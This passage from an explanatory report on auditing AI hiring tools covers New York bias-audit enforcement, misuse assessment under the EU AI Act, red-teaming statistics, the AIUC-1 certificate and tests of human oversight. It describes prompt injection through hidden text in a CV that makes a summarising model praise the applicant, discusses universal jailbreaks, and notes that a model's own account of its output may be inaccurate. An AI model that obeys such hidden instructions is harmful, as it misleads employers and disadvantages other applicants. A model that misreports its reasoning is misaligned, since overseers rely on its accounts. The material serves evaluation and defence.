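A later and larger collection has similar gaps. For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues searched for every audit published between July 2023 and early November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports, including audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. Some employers and auditors had replaced the previous year's audit with the new one at the same web address. DCWP keeps no public collection, so nobody can reliably follow a tool from year to year.

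Gerchick and colleagues also found that many tools could break the four-fifths rule once applicants whose sex or ethnicity was missing were taken into account. Suppose an audit of Penhallow's program covers 400 men, of whom 120 pass, and 400 women, of whom 104 pass. The women's pass rate divided by the men's is 0.87. Another 200 applicants did not state their sex, and 45 of them passed. If those were 35 of 100 men and 10 of 100 women, the true ratio would be 0.74. The auditor only has to report that 200 applicants did not state their sex.

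### What the auditors said in interviews

Lara Groves, Jacob Metcalf and colleagues interviewed people in the audit industry for *Auditing Work* (2024), a companion study to *Null Compliance*. The interviewees' accounts were less reassuring than the published figures. Wright and colleagues report that interviewees believed many of the tools on the market, and possibly most, break the four-fifths rule. Several audit firms also had clients who paid for an audit of a tool that the law covered and then declined to publish the audit.

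Selective publication on this scale could produce the pattern in the published audits. For example, 40 employers might each commission an audit, and half of the tools might have a ratio below 0.8. If 18 of the 20 employers with good results published them, and only one of the 20 with bad results did, 18 of the 19 public audits would look good. However, the accounts of selective publication are recollections from people who sell audits, and they don't include a count of how many clients withheld a report. The one case that Wright and colleagues could trace is consistent with these accounts. An employer had taken down an audit that showed ratios below 0.8 for two groups, and it did not answer when they asked why.

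Gerchick and colleagues report that the interviewees also struggled to get data. The employer usually hires the auditor, but the supplier built the model and holds its training data. Wright and colleagues note that typically neither the employer nor the auditor has direct access to the model or the data. Penhallow could meet the auditor's request by exporting a spreadsheet of scores. The auditor could calculate every ratio the rule requires from that spreadsheet without running the program, and she might not notice if it left out a month with poor results.

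Cen and Alur (2024) point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that an audit may exclude certain periods of historical data as long as the summary discloses this. The rule also leaves the auditor to decide how to get access to the algorithm, which evidence to collect and how to interpret it. The people Groves and colleagues interviewed worried that bad actors would use this freedom to pick favourable data. They also disagreed about who counts as a legitimate auditor, according to the summary of the study in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025).

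Honest auditors can also report different figures for the same program. One might treat Penhallow's program as a scoring tool and report the ratio of 0.85 at the median. Another might find that an employer automatically rejects everyone below a high cut-off, treat the program as a selection tool, and report 0.65. Both could defend their choice under the rule, but an applicant who read only one summary would not know that the other figure was possible.

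### The state checks the city's reviewers

The New York State Comptroller audited DCWP's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025 and published the findings in December 2025. DCWP had reviewed 32 companies that had published bias audits and found one case of non-compliance. State auditors reviewed the same 32 companies and found at least 17 potential cases, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

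Timko and Schmidt explain in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the 17 concerned the quality of the bias audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and how employers had posted the results. They work for DCI, a consultancy that offers such audits and so gains from stricter enforcement.

The comparison tests DCWP's reviewers. It shows that two teams can read the same published audits and disagree widely about whether they comply. Checking the bias auditors' figures would require auditing the same tools again on the same data. Some of the 17 potential violations may turn out to be the bias auditors' failures, such as a lack of independence, but nobody has confirmed any of them, and one company could account for several. The state auditors could also have been too strict.

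The 32 companies are also not representative of New York's employers. DCWP took them from lists of companies known to have published an audit, compiled by Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union. An employer that used a covered tool but published no audit could not have been in the sample.

DCWP's reviewers did not use the agency's own enforcement workbook or consult the city's technology office, which had agreed to advise them. In the *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (2025), the agency's head at the time told the city council that the agency was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the law.

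DCWP mostly waited for complaints and received very few, possibly in part because some got lost. When state auditors made test calls to the city's 311 hotline, 75% of the calls never reached DCWP. An operator told one caller to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law. Applicants also have little information on which to base a complaint, because an employer that has decided the law does not apply sends no notice.

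### The city's reply and what changed in 2026

DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. According to Timko and Schmidt, DCWP promised to track complaints properly, consult the technology office, monitor whether employers renew their audits each year, and ask for interviews and demonstrations of tools.

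The agency would not commit to finding out why so few people complain or to setting up a process for finding violations without a complaint. It also would not commit to fully investigating the potential violations that the state auditors had identified, although it might review some of them. These refusals weaken its claim about non-compliance, because an agency that neither looks for violations nor asks why so few people report them would have little evidence of non-compliance even if it were common.

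Sam Levine, who had run consumer protection at the US Federal Trade Commission, took over the agency in January 2026, within weeks of the report. Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026) describes lawsuits and settlements in his first months over delivery workers' pay and illegal fees for job seekers, but no case about hiring software. By November the agency had more money, more staff and a new research and analytics division, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026). The law firm includes algorithmic decision-making among Levine's early priorities and advises companies to list their automated hiring tools.

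None of this has yet produced a known penalty under Local Law 144. In August, *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) still described tighter enforcement as a possibility if DCWP carried out the recommendations. The rule has not changed either. DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)* lists the version that took effect on 5 July 2023. An employer can still decide for itself that a tool is outside the law, without telling anyone.

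Connecticut has borrowed from New York's law but left out the compulsory audits. From October 2027, employers there will have to tell applicants when an automated tool plays a substantial part in a decision, which data it uses and where the data comes from. Cunningham and Witt add that courts may consider evidence of anti-bias testing when they judge a discrimination claim. This gives employers a reason to test their tools and present favorable results in court, but they don't have to publish results that show bias.

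## Assessing the risk of misuse

A bias audit like New York's takes the employer's use of a tool as given. To assess misuse, an auditor has to consider how else employers might use the tool and how outsiders might attack or manipulate it.

### Three misuses of one program

Penhallow's instructions to customers say that a recruiter must decide whom to reject, and that the score alone must never do so.

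A retailer that is cutting jobs uploads the CVs of its own staff and dismisses the people with the lowest scores. The program was trained on hiring decisions, and nobody has tested whether its scores reflect how well existing employees work. Penhallow's bias tests don't cover this use either, because they compared only applicants.

A haulage company uses the program to hire drivers, as Penhallow intended. But the company breaks a condition of use, because it copies the scores into its own recruitment software, which rejects everyone below 60 with no recruiter involved.

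An applicant adds a sentence to her CV that a human reader will not notice. It instructs the language model that writes Penhallow's summaries to praise her. Security specialists call this prompt injection. A language model receives its developer's instructions and the CV as one stretch of text, and cannot reliably distinguish the parts it should follow. If the injection succeeds, it harms the employer and the other applicants.

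Under the AI Act, a system's intended purpose includes the conditions of use the provider sets. The retailer and the haulage company are therefore both misusing the program, in ways Penhallow could foresee. The applicant's trick is an attack, and it falls mainly under Article 15, which requires high-risk systems to withstand attempts by outsiders to alter their output.

An auditor needs different evidence for each case. A contract may deter the retailer, but the applicant has never signed one. Testers who attack the program may find the applicant's trick, but they won't find the retailer's misuse, because the program gives the retailer normal scores.

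### What Article 9 requires

Article 9 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to manage its risks for as long as the system is in use. The provider must evaluate the risks to health, safety and fundamental rights that could arise from the system's intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse. It must also evaluate risks discovered once customers are using the system.

The provider must then deal with these risks in a set order. It first removes or reduces them through design as far as technically feasible, then adds controls for those it cannot eliminate, and finally gives users information and, where appropriate, training. The remaining risk must be acceptable. The provider must also test the system before sale, against metrics and probability thresholds it has set in advance.

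In the haulage company's case, this order means that a warning in the manual would be a weak answer if Penhallow could stop automatic rejection by switching off the export of scores. Penhallow might object that other customers export scores for legitimate reasons, such as checking them for bias. An auditor could then ask why Penhallow doesn't wait to export scores until a recruiter has recorded a decision.

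Article 9 covers only risks that a provider can reasonably reduce through design or technical information, so Penhallow isn't answerable for everything its customers do. What counts as foreseeable also changes with experience. Once Penhallow has caught one employer scoring its staff, it has to treat that misuse as foreseeable.

Penhallow's self-assessment under the Act covers Article 9 too. According to AESIA, the provider must also verify that its monitoring after sale matches its technical documentation. Suppose the hospital group wants an independent opinion and asks its examiner to assess misuse as well.

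### Listing and rating the misuses

The examiner starts by listing possible misuses. She can ask what each group that comes into contact with the program, including recruiters, managers, applicants and Penhallow's own staff, could gain by misusing it. Complaints and sales enquiries are useful too. If two prospective customers have asked whether the program could help with redundancies, the retailer's idea belongs on the list.

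No method produces a complete list, but an examiner can roughly estimate how much is missing by having two teams list misuses separately. Suppose one team lists 20 misuses and the other 15, with ten on both lists. The second team found half of the misuses the first team found. If it also found half of all misuses, there are 30 in total, and the two teams together missed five. The true number is probably higher, because both teams will think of the obvious misuses and tend to miss the strange ones.

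Next she rates how likely each misuse is and how much harm it would do. Many risk assessments use scales of one to five and multiply the two numbers:

| Misuse | Likelihood | Harm | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| An employer uses scores to choose whom to dismiss | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| An employer rejects applicants automatically | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| An applicant hides instructions in a CV | 5 | 2 | 10 |

The products look more precise than they are. A harm score of four does not mean twice as much harm as a score of two, and the tie between the first and last rows means very little. The table is still useful for deciding what to examine first, provided the examiner asks where each number came from. For example, if Penhallow's monthly account search caught three of its 200 customers scoring their staff last year, a likelihood of two is hard to defend.

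### Checking the safeguards

The UK government's AI Security Institute tests advanced AI models and the safeguards meant to prevent their misuse. Its *Principles for safeguard evaluation* (2025) sets out a five-step process. It addresses developers of the most capable models, who worry mainly about users seeking help with serious crimes, but the steps also suit a small supplier.

The developer first states what its safeguards must achieve, against whom and on what assumptions. For example, Penhallow's contract forbids customers from scoring current staff. Written as a testable requirement for safeguards, this becomes "Penhallow must prevent customers from scoring current staff".

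In the second step, the developer describes its safeguards. The institute distinguishes safeguards that stop users from getting harmful behaviour out of the system, those that keep certain people from using it, and those that keep the other safeguards effective over time. Penhallow uses a filter to detect hidden text in CVs, checks who opens an account, and updates the filter monthly.

Third, the developer gathers evidence that the safeguards work. This can include attacks by a red team, tests on existing data sets and automated attacks. The institute recommends that outsiders either collect some of this evidence or review it. Fourth, the developer plans regular reassessments, because people keep finding new ways round safeguards. Finally, the developer decides whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient and writes down why, ideally in a form that others can criticise.

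The principles date from February 2025, and the institute said it expected to update them. They do not set a pass mark or an interval between reassessments, and they do not come with a certificate. An examiner can use them to find a missing step, but needs another source for a limit on how often a safeguard may fail.

The enforcement of terms of use needs to be tested. The examiner can read the clause that forbids scoring current staff, but she learns more by opening a trial account, uploading 50 invented CVs from employees of one company, and waiting to see whether Penhallow's monthly search finds them. The search looks for the employer's own e-mail addresses. If the invented employees use private addresses and nobody at Penhallow notices, she has found a weakness in how the clause is enforced.

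### Red teaming

Red teaming means testing a system by trying to make it behave harmfully. For the hospital group, the red team submits CVs with hidden instructions and checks whether the summaries change.

The team has to define what counts as a successful attack before it starts testing. A summary may call an applicant "outstanding" because she deserves it, so the team submits each CV several times with and without the hidden text, as in the bias tests with changed names. It then checks whether the hidden text improves the summary by more than the usual variation. The team should also test the complete product, because the language model alone might follow an instruction that Penhallow's filter would have removed.

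A finding of "no successful attack" depends on how skilled the testers were and how long they had. CIR Magazine's *AI safeguards 'improving' as systems advance* summarises two years of tests by the AI Security Institute, whose red team could get round the safeguards of every system it tested. Finding a universal jailbreak, a general way round a model's safety rules, used to take the team minutes but now takes considerably longer. A less skilled team, or the same team with less time, might have reported that the newer systems were secure.

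A red-team report should therefore state how many hours the team spent, what it knew about the system and which methods it tried. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* (2025) uses red-team results to estimate how much effort it takes to evade the safeguards, then uses that estimate to help estimate risk. For Penhallow, an estimate of effort is more informative than a pass or a fail. A trick that takes a specialist three weeks is a small problem if it only produces a flattering summary, unless the specialist publishes it and every applicant can copy it in a minute.

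The client also shouldn't see the test cases in advance. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that auditors of the leading AI companies protect their criteria against gaming. If Penhallow had the red team's test CVs a month early, it could adjust its filter to catch those but few others.

### What 300 failed attacks show

Suppose the red team makes 300 attempts and none succeeds. If each attempt has the same probability p of success and the attempts are independent, the probability of no success in n attempts is:

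P(no success) = (1 − p)ⁿ

If 1% of attacks worked, the chance of seeing 300 failures in a row would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. At 95% confidence, 300 straight failures therefore rule out success rates above roughly 1%, but not lower ones. When all n attempts fail, the upper limit is approximately 3/n.

A rate of 1% sounds low, but attackers can try more than once. The probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds is:

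P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

For 100 attempts at 1% each, it is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. The table applies both formulas to red teams of different sizes:

| Attempts without a success | Highest success rate not ruled out | Chance of at least one success in 100 attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | over 99.9% |
| 300 | 1% | 63% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 9.5% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1% |

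To get the last figure below 5%, the team would need about 5,840 attempts without a success.

An applicant is in a worse position than someone attacking a chatbot, because she gets one try per application and rarely learns whether it worked. But the hospital group has to consider all its applicants together. If it receives 20,000 applications a year and 1% of them contain hidden instructions, it faces 200 attempts. If each has a 1% chance of success, about two would succeed, and the chance of at least one success is 87%.

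### When attempts are not independent

Red teams rarely make 300 unrelated attempts. More often they take, say, ten methods and write 30 versions of each. If the wording hardly matters and a method either works or doesn't, the team has made only ten observations. When no attempt succeeds, the 95% upper limit is then 26% of methods of that kind, instead of 1% of attempts. The right limit lies somewhere between the two, and an examiner can't tell where unless the report shows the results for each method.

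The calculation for attackers has the same weakness. An average success rate of 1% could mean that one method in a hundred works every time and the rest never do. An attacker who picks one method at random and repeats it 100 times then has a 1% chance of success, while one who tries each method once is certain to succeed. Real attackers also learn from their failures and share what works, so later attempts are more likely to succeed than earlier ones. But a supplier that closes an account after five suspicious requests may stop attackers before they can make 100 attempts.

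The same caution applies to layered safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an update from an international panel chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, found that developers increasingly combine safeguards in training, deployment and later monitoring, and that the success rate of prompt injection had been falling. Suppose Penhallow's filter and language model each stop 90% of hidden instructions when tested separately. If they fail independently, only 1% of hidden instructions succeed. But the instructions that get past the filter may be the ones that sound most natural, and the model may follow half of those, which would make the success rate 5%. An examiner should therefore measure the combined rate directly instead of calculating it from separate tests.

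### Errors by automated graders

Reading 3,000 summaries is tedious, so red teams often use a second AI model to decide which attacks succeeded. This grader also makes mistakes. Suppose 15 of the 3,000 attacks (0.5%) succeed, and the grader recognises 80% of the successes but wrongly flags 1% of the failures. It will flag about 42 attacks, of which 12 are real successes and 30 are false alarms.

A person can check the 42 attempts that the grader marked as successes in an hour or two and remove the false alarms. The three successes that the grader missed are much harder to find among the 2,958 attempts it marked as failures. If the examiner rereads 200 of those at random, she has an 81% chance of finding none of the three. She could instead plant attempts whose outcome she already knows and count how many the grader marks correctly. If it detects only 80% of successes, the upper limit on the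 success rate after a clean result in 300 attempts is about 1.2% instead of 1%.

### AIUC-1, a certificate that requires attacks

Unlike the audit rules for ISO/IEC 42001, AIUC-1 requires someone to attack the product as a test. AIUC-1 is a private standard for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with some independence, such as sending messages or making payments. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an American start-up that also sells insurance for such systems, launched the standard in 2025.

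Several established organisations have since become involved. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* advertises the certificate as combining adversarial testing with a structured audit. Bramwell (2026) reported in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* that the professional body of American accountants partnered with AIUC in October 2026 on a certification for AI systems and agents.

Penhallow is planning an assistant that reads CVs, writes to applicants and books interviews. A hidden instruction in a CV could then get the applicant an interview as well as a flattering summary. If Penhallow applies for AIUC-1, an outside auditor accredited by AIUC assesses its controls, while AIUC runs the technical tests, reviews the results and issues the certificate.

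AIUC's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a submission to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, reproduces the requirements as of 15 July 2026. AIUC updates the standard often, so a customer should ask which release a certificate refers to. Under the July release, Penhallow's main repeat duties would be:

| When | What has to happen |
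|---|---|
| Before a major change goes live | Penhallow tests the system itself, and a named person approves the change |
| At least every three months | Outside experts test for harmful outputs, outputs outside the system's scope, invented facts, unauthorised actions and other high risks on Penhallow's own list |
| At least every three months | Testers attack the system with prompt injection and similar methods |
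| Every year | AIUC and the auditor reassess the system for the certificate |

Schellman, the first audit firm that AIUC accredited, describes the tests as thousands of adversarial scenarios derived from real incidents. By the arithmetic above, 3,000 independent attempts without a success would put the upper limit on the success rate at 0.1%. But scenarios derived from a limited number of past incidents are unlikely to be independent, and they may not include attack methods developed later.

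The public results include few figures about the testing. When the accountancy firm KPMG received a certificate for one of its agents, it reported that the testers had found no critical or major vulnerabilities, according to CFO Dive. To interpret this result, a reader would also need to know how many attempts the testers made, how many methods they used, and how they distinguished major vulnerabilities from minor ones.

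AIUC-1 is strongest on attacks and weaker on misuse by customers. Two of its requirements have "misuse" in their titles, one on cyberattacks and one on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm. For both, a company may either implement safeguards or document them. The standard also requires an acceptable-use policy, but the examples of forbidden behaviour are mostly things a user types into the system. Monitoring across all risk categories is optional. An assessment would probably miss the retailer that dismisses its lowest-scoring staff unless Penhallow had put that risk on its own list. If it had, outside testers would have to examine the risk every quarter.

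In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, Zeltser points to another gap. The standard doesn't define "AI agent", so the supplier decides which agent to certify, and with which tools and data. Penhallow could certify the interview assistant and leave out the program that scores the CVs. Zeltser advises buyers to check which versions and tools the audit covered and to ask for the latest quarterly results, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit.

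### Updates after the certificate

Quarterly testing is frequent for certification, but software changes faster. If Penhallow releases a new version of its assistant every two weeks, outside testers will see about one version in six. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. They propose that each finding state its assumptions and expire automatically when one of them no longer holds. A finding about Penhallow might hold only for a named version of the language model, a named version of the filter, and CVs in English.

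In its submission, AIUC lists changes that should lead to a reassessment, including a new model or model provider, new instructions to the model, changes to its safeguards or tools, a new group of users, and a serious incident. AIUC generally prefers to retest only the parts that a change affects, which is cheaper but assumes that someone can identify them. For example, a small change to the instructions that makes summaries shorter could also make the model more likely to follow instructions in hidden text, and nobody would think to test for that.

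Thresholds can miss such effects as well. AIUC-1 gives the example of a company requiring approval for any change that moves its test results by 10% or more. If an update leaves summary quality unchanged but raises the success rate of attacks from 1% to 3%, an average over all the tests will barely change. Penhallow should therefore track attacks separately and repeat its stored attacks on every release. This takes little work, though it can only show that the stored attacks still fail.

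Some changes are outside the supplier's control. Penhallow rents its language model from a larger company, which may alter or withdraw it. Davis and colleagues report that Belo, an Argentine financial start-up, lost access to Anthropic's Claude without warning, which disrupted more than 60 accounts. A supplier in that position might have to switch to another model within days, and its red-team results would then apply to a product it no longer sells.

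The AI Act requires a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". Because Penhallow assesses its own program, it is also the first to decide whether an update is substantial. It has an obvious reason to say no. An examiner who wants to test that decision should ask for the results of the attacks run before and after the update.

### Harm at a customer the auditor never visits

The retailer and the haulage company cause harm on their own premises, using a program that works as designed. AIUC sells certificates to suppliers, but accepts that a certificate alone does not show that a customer has set up and controlled the system properly. It recommends that each customer assess its own use. A careful hospital group may do so, but an employer that wants to use the scores to dismiss staff has no reason to.

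The examiner therefore has to rely on Penhallow's monitoring and incident records. For each incident, she would want to know what went wrong, how Penhallow found out, how long that took, who was harmed and what changed afterwards. AIUC suggests recording near misses, such as a hidden instruction that a recruiter happened to notice, in the same way. For incidents involving the language model, Penhallow should keep the original CV, the model's output and a log of its actions, because the model's account of why it wrote something may not match what happened.

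An incident log may be empty because nobody misused the program or because nobody looked. The examiner's trial accounts help to show which. Suppose she opens ten accounts that score invented staff, and Penhallow's search finds six. If it finds real cases at the same rate, the three it caught last year suggest a total of about five. With only ten trials, the search's true detection rate could be from 26% to 88%, so the total could be from three to eleven, but Penhallow has probably missed some cases.

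She can do less about automatic rejection. Penhallow's logs might show that the haulage company exported 2,000 scores and that its recruiters opened only 150 CVs. The logs would look the same whether the company's software rejected the other 1,850 applicants or a recruiter with too little time read the top of the list and rejected the rest, as the instructions allow.

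## Assessing human oversight

The haulage company's logs could not show whether its recruiters had exercised any judgement, and Penhallow cannot make the company let an examiner watch them work. But the hospital group ordered the assessment and employs the recruiters who use the program, so it can let the examiner sit beside them as they work.

### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. This oversight should prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including the risks of foreseeable misuse. The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, is the same as before the 2026 amendments. The provider must supply the system in a way that enables the people who oversee it to:

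- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for faults and unexpected behaviour,
- remain aware that they may rely too much on its output (automation bias),
- interpret the output correctly,
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output, and
- intervene in its operation or bring it to a safe stop.

At the hospital group, a recruiter should know, for example, that nobody has tested the program on French CVs, and that a score of 70 does not mean a 70% chance of doing the job well. She should be able to invite an applicant the program ranked 300th. The provider can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the customer to carry out, or do both. For systems that identify people at a distance by their faces or other physical traits, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though police, border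 and asylum authorities may be exempt.

Article 14 lists what people must be able to do, so Penhallow could satisfy every point while a recruiter reads the top 20 applications and ignores the other 380. The requirement to be aware of automation bias is especially weak, because people can know about a bias and still have it. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) questions whether the law should regulate the bias directly instead of requiring awareness of it.

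Article 26 requires employers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The German engineering association VDE describes human oversight as a risk control that the provider must implement and verify.

### What an examiner can check

AESIA's (2025) non-binding guide to human oversight translates Article 14 into measures that a company can adopt and document. Among other things, AESIA asks the customer to decide how much the system may do alone. For example, a person can approve each action before it takes effect, or the system can act and a person can reverse the action afterwards. AESIA generally recommends prior approval for high-risk systems, because a later reversal may not undo the harm to someone's rights. Under either arrangement, people must be able to switch the system off immediately.

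The guide also recommends training everyone who works with the system and assessing what they learned. The interface should suit its user, so a recruiter and a software engineer would see different explanations of the same score. The log should record what the system proposed and what the person did.

An examiner at the hospital group could turn this advice into the following checks:

| Subject | What she can check | What she still would not know |
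|---|---|---|
| Authority | Whether recruiters may invite low-ranked applicants without a manager's approval | Whether they ever do |
| Training | Course materials and test results | Whether recruiters apply the lesson on a busy afternoon |
| Workload | Applications per recruiter and the time allowed | Whether recruiters spend that time reading CVs |
| Interface | Whether the screen shows reasons and known limits, and how many steps an override takes | Whether the reasons help anyone notice a wrong score |
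| Logs | The program's recommendation and the recruiter's decision for each applicant | Which of the two was right |

Assessors can check a reviewer's workload with simple arithmetic. A recruiter who has four hours to review 400 applications can spend 36 seconds on each. If a proper review takes two minutes, she needs more than 13 hours.

The examiner also needs to check that the logs are accurate. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026) point out in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* that the system under audit usually generates the evidence and its provider could alter it. The examiner could compare a sample of Penhallow's log entries with the hospital group's own interview calendar.

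A European standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, is in draft. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) is the German edition of the draft, which was open for comment from 7 August to 7 October 2026. Its contents list includes separate clauses on awareness of automation bias, testing for that bias, overload, reaction times and the review of who oversees what. Another part of the series covers logging, and CEN-CENELEC sent that part out for comment in May. ISO/IEC's *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025) is a draft for organisations of every type, but as guidance it will recommend measures without requiring them.

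### Checklists and their limits

All the checks in the table concern conditions that oversight requires. A recruiter needs authority and time to oversee the program, but one who has both may still approve whatever it recommends.

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two ways of assessing oversight. With a checklist, an assessor might check whether the overseer has had adequate training and whether the system has a stop button. In an empirical test, people would supervise the system for a set time while the assessor measures whether they catch its errors. Checklists take little effort, but an assessor who relies on them may assume that oversight works without testing it. Empirical tests take time and need someone who knows how to run studies with human participants.

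The paper suggests combining the checklist with a test, for instance by adding the test when the checklist gives an unclear result. But a checklist can give a clear result even when the oversight doesn't work.

AESIA's guide includes a practical test called "forced error" mode. In a test environment, the system deliberately produces some wrong outputs, and the customer checks whether its staff notice. In one of the guide's examples, a system for awarding social aid proposes an amount that does not fit a family's income, and the official has to spot the mistake and enter the right range. However, the guide's list of 32 documents includes manuals that describe this mode but not the test results, so a supplier and its customer could complete the list without reporting how many errors anyone caught.

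### Four conditions of effective oversight

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, offer a more demanding account than a checklist. They argue that a person's oversight is effective if and only if the person has all of the following:

- **Causal power:** she can make a real difference to the system or its effects. An override that a manager always reverses does not count.
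- **Epistemic access:** she knows enough about the situation to recognise a risk and choose a remedy.
- **Self-control:** she can decide on a course of action and follow it through, which includes staying attentive.
- **Fitting intentions:** she wants to reduce the risks.

On this account, a person with causal power, epistemic access and self-control is morally responsible for the outcome. To be an effective overseer, she must also want to do the job properly.

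The conditions help an examiner find causes that a checklist would miss. In hiring, the recruiter who is supposed to prevent unfairness often also has to deliver the best candidates quickly. If she can correct an unfair ranking only by inviting people who look weaker on paper, her two jobs conflict. Even a sensible-looking control can weaken oversight. If the hospital group makes recruiters write a report after every override, they may stop overriding. When software is nearly always right, people also reasonably turn their attention elsewhere and then miss the rare mistake.

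Some remedies follow from the same analysis. Recruiters could judge an application before they see its score, so that it does not influence what they notice. A tool could also remove applications that the program has obviously treated fairly, leaving recruiters fewer to read. The examiner would have to test that tool too, because recruiters would never see an unfairly treated application that it removed by mistake. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), based on workshops with potential users, adds that overseers need work that feels meaningful, because bored or dissatisfied people are less likely to form the right intentions.

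*Don't blame me* (2026), an experiment on responsibility, gives the account some support. Participants oversaw a system in a scenario that ended in a drone crash. Those who had no meaningful choice felt they knew less and had less influence on the crash than those who had one. The finding concerns how people felt about their role and does not show that people with a choice catch more errors.

Sterz and colleagues do not specify how much of each condition is enough, because that depends on the setting. An examiner who interviews the hospital group's recruiters could therefore wrongly conclude that they meet all four conditions.

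### Evidence that oversight often fails

Lawmakers widely adopted human oversight before anyone had shown that it worked. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) analysed 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents from around the world. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by a machine, 14 stressed human discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human involvement without defining the term precisely.

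Green then compared these policies with research on how people use algorithms, and concluded that people mostly cannot provide the protection the policies are meant to ensure. Police in London who used live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they were. American judges who used risk scores often overrode recommendations to release defendants, and were often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. However, child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their algorithm's errors.

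Green argues that ineffective oversight can be worse than none because it makes a poor algorithm look acceptable and lets the supplier blame the person who approved its output. Green would require a government agency to show evidence that people can oversee an algorithm before the agency adopts it. The review covers many settings but does not combine the studies into a single estimate, so the hospital group can't use it to estimate how often its own recruiters would fail at oversight.

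An experiment at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre is closer to Penhallow's case. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from an AI system. Some received recommendations from a discriminatory system and others from one programmed to be fair. The researchers reported in a conference abstract that participants followed the recommendations in 55% of cases, whichever system they came from.

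The equal rates matter more than the 55%, which partly depends on how difficult the choices were. If the professionals had recognised discriminatory advice, they would have rejected it more often. Their oversight did not prevent discrimination. According to the EU Policy Lab (2025), the fair system reduced gender bias in the final decisions but did not eliminate it, and participants' own biases still had an effect. In follow-up interviews summarised by the European Commission, participants put their company's interests ahead of fairness. Sterz and colleagues had described this conflict between two jobs.

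Kyra Wilson and colleagues found a stronger effect in *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025). They asked 528 people, recruited online, to choose applicants for 16 kinds of job with help from a simulated AI model. Without the model, or with a neutral one, participants chose white and non-white applicants at equal rates. When the model favoured one group, participants also favoured that group in up to 90% of cases. They were not professional recruiters and had no real vacancy to fill, so the size of the effect may not carry over to the hospital group. But because they chose evenly without the model, it is hard to attribute the result to their own prejudices.

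Oversight can also fail when people reject good advice. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues combined results from 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two did better alone.

### A test with planted errors

The hospital group's examiner can plant errors to test how well its recruiters detect them. She takes 500 applications from an earlier hiring round, which a panel of experienced recruiters has already assessed. The program recommends an interview or a rejection for each one. She leaves unchanged 450 recommendations that the panel agrees with and reverses another 50 so that they are wrong. Two recruiters, Ana and Ben, then review all 500.

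| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Total overrides | 65 of 500 (13%) | 65 of 500 (13%) |
| Wrong recommendations overridden | 20 of 50 (40%) | 7 of 50 (14%) |
| Right recommendations overridden | 45 of 450 (10%) | 58 of 450 (12.9%) |

Ben's 65 overrides caught seven wrong recommendations, which is no better than chance, since overriding 65 at random would catch 6.5 on average. An auditor who counted only the overrides in the log would still rate him the same as Ana.

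Markus Langer, Kevin Baum and Nadine Schlicker proposed in 2024 that researchers analyse human oversight with signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out a signal from noise. A reviewer's override rate depends on both sensitivity, which is how well the reviewer can tell wrong recommendations from right ones, and response bias, which is how readily the reviewer overrides regardless of the evidence. Signal detection theory separates the two.

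The usual measure of sensitivity is d′ (pronounced "d prime"). Suppose that each recommendation gives the reviewer a stronger or weaker impression that something is wrong, and that she overrides it if the impression passes a certain threshold. Right recommendations sometimes look suspicious and wrong ones sometimes look fine, so the impressions form two overlapping bell curves. If the curves are equally wide, d′ is the distance between their peaks, in standard deviations:

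d′ = z(share of wrong recommendations overridden) − z(share of right recommendations overridden)

The function z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. For example, z(0.10) is −1.28 because 10% of the area under the curve lies to the left of −1.28.

Ana: d′ = z(0.40) − z(0.10) = −0.25 + 1.28 = 1.03

Ben: d′ = z(0.14) − z(0.129) = −1.08 + 1.13 = 0.05

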